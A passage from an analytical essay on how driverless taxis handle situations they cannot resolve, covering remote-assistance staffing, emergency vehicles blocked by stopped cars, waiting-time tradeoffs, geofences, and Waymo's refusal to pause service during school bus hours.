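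Fallen trees could cause the same problem. One tree on a calm day produces a few requests, which an assistant can answer easily, but a storm can bring down dozens of trees within an hour and cut power to traffic lights at the same time. Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, and from forecasts of trips and mileage. That should work well on ordinary days, but the records contain few such storms.

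### The cost of stopping

Stopping is a sensible default because a stationary car rarely injures anyone directly. Understanding AI's 2023 article *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes how Waymo and Cruise cars stopped and waited for instructions when their software was uncertain about what was happening. This was usually no more than a nuisance, but it could also cause a crash. In one case, a Cruise car braked hard for a windblown bag and the vehicle behind rear-ended the car.

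The worst effects can fall on people nowhere near the car. During the power cut, stopped Waymo taxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. The hotline was slow for the same reason as the assistants, since the power cut that stranded the taxis also led many other people to call about them.

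When neither the car nor a remote assistant can solve the problem, someone has to go to the car. Motional says it may send its own field staff, but sometimes whoever is nearest has to help. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that the company relied too much on emergency crews for this. In its letter, Tesla defends low-speed remote driving by arguing that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for anyone to arrive.

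It is harder to tell how common these obstructions are. Understanding AI counted more than 60 fire department reports about Waymo and Cruise cars in 2023, over about 4 million miles of driving in San Francisco, or fewer than one per 60,000 miles. Human drivers get in the way of ambulances too, but there are no comparable figures for them.

NHTSA took a stricter view in a July 2026 letter to developers. It called the failure to detect and respond properly to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare edge cases. This is a fair standard for a large fleet. If one driver meets a situation once a year, a fleet of 3,000 taxis will meet it about eight times a day, even if each taxi drives no more than that driver.

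Software can account for these delays to others when it decides how long to wait. The waiting calculation included only the taxi's own delay, with a penalty of 1 unit per second. If one driver is stuck behind the taxi and that driver's time counts equally, the penalty rises to 2 units per second, and the best wait falls from 29 seconds to 15. Delaying an ambulance would carry a far higher penalty, so the taxi should immediately look for a safe way to clear its path.

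Improving where cars stop is safer than simply programming them to keep moving. Waymo's taxis drove past school buses partly because the software ranked clearing the way above staying stopped. A taxi that asks for help from the middle of a junction needs an answer at once, but it could wait several minutes without blocking anyone if it pulled into a parking space first.

### Keeping cars away from the problem

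A company can also keep its cars out of situations they can't yet handle by narrowing the operational design domain, as Waymo did when it withdrew from freeways. This is an honest way to deal with a known weakness, because the company admits a specific limit and has to produce evidence before removing it. A software update, by contrast, leaves the public exposed while the company finds out whether the update worked.

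Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to stop operating during school bus hours, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The company said it handles thousands of school bus encounters safely each week. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools made the same request.

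A pause during school hours reduces safety as well as fare revenue. Waymo's taxis were driving more than 4 million miles a week in February. Suppose a tenth of those miles were in Austin and the pause removed an eighth of them, or 50,000 miles a week (both shares are invented). Waymo's published record implies about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have. If human drivers replaced all the lost miles, there would be five or six more injury crashes over a 36-week school year, whereas the Austin violations had injured nobody.

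That comparison probably favours Waymo too much. Some passengers would walk, take a bus or travel later instead, and the insurance institute's small Austin sample showed no reduction in crashes. Most injury crashes are also far less serious than hitting a child at a school bus, and the chance that a taxi passing a school bus will hit a child is unknown.

Waymo also had narrower options. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the taxis, or using online tracking software to avoid the buses. If taxis stayed off a few blocks around each bus stop for ten minutes, most trips could go ahead with a small detour. Such limits suit school buses because their routes and times are known in advance.

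Other dangers become known only once they have started. San Francisco expects Waymo to obey emergency geofences, which are digital boundaries around areas driverless cars should avoid. A geofence could have kept the Cruise taxis off Clay Street once the fire department had closed it, but it couldn't have protected the first car to reach a newly fallen tree. To protect that car, a company would have to restrict service when forecasters warn of high winds, even though no tree will block a street on many of those days.
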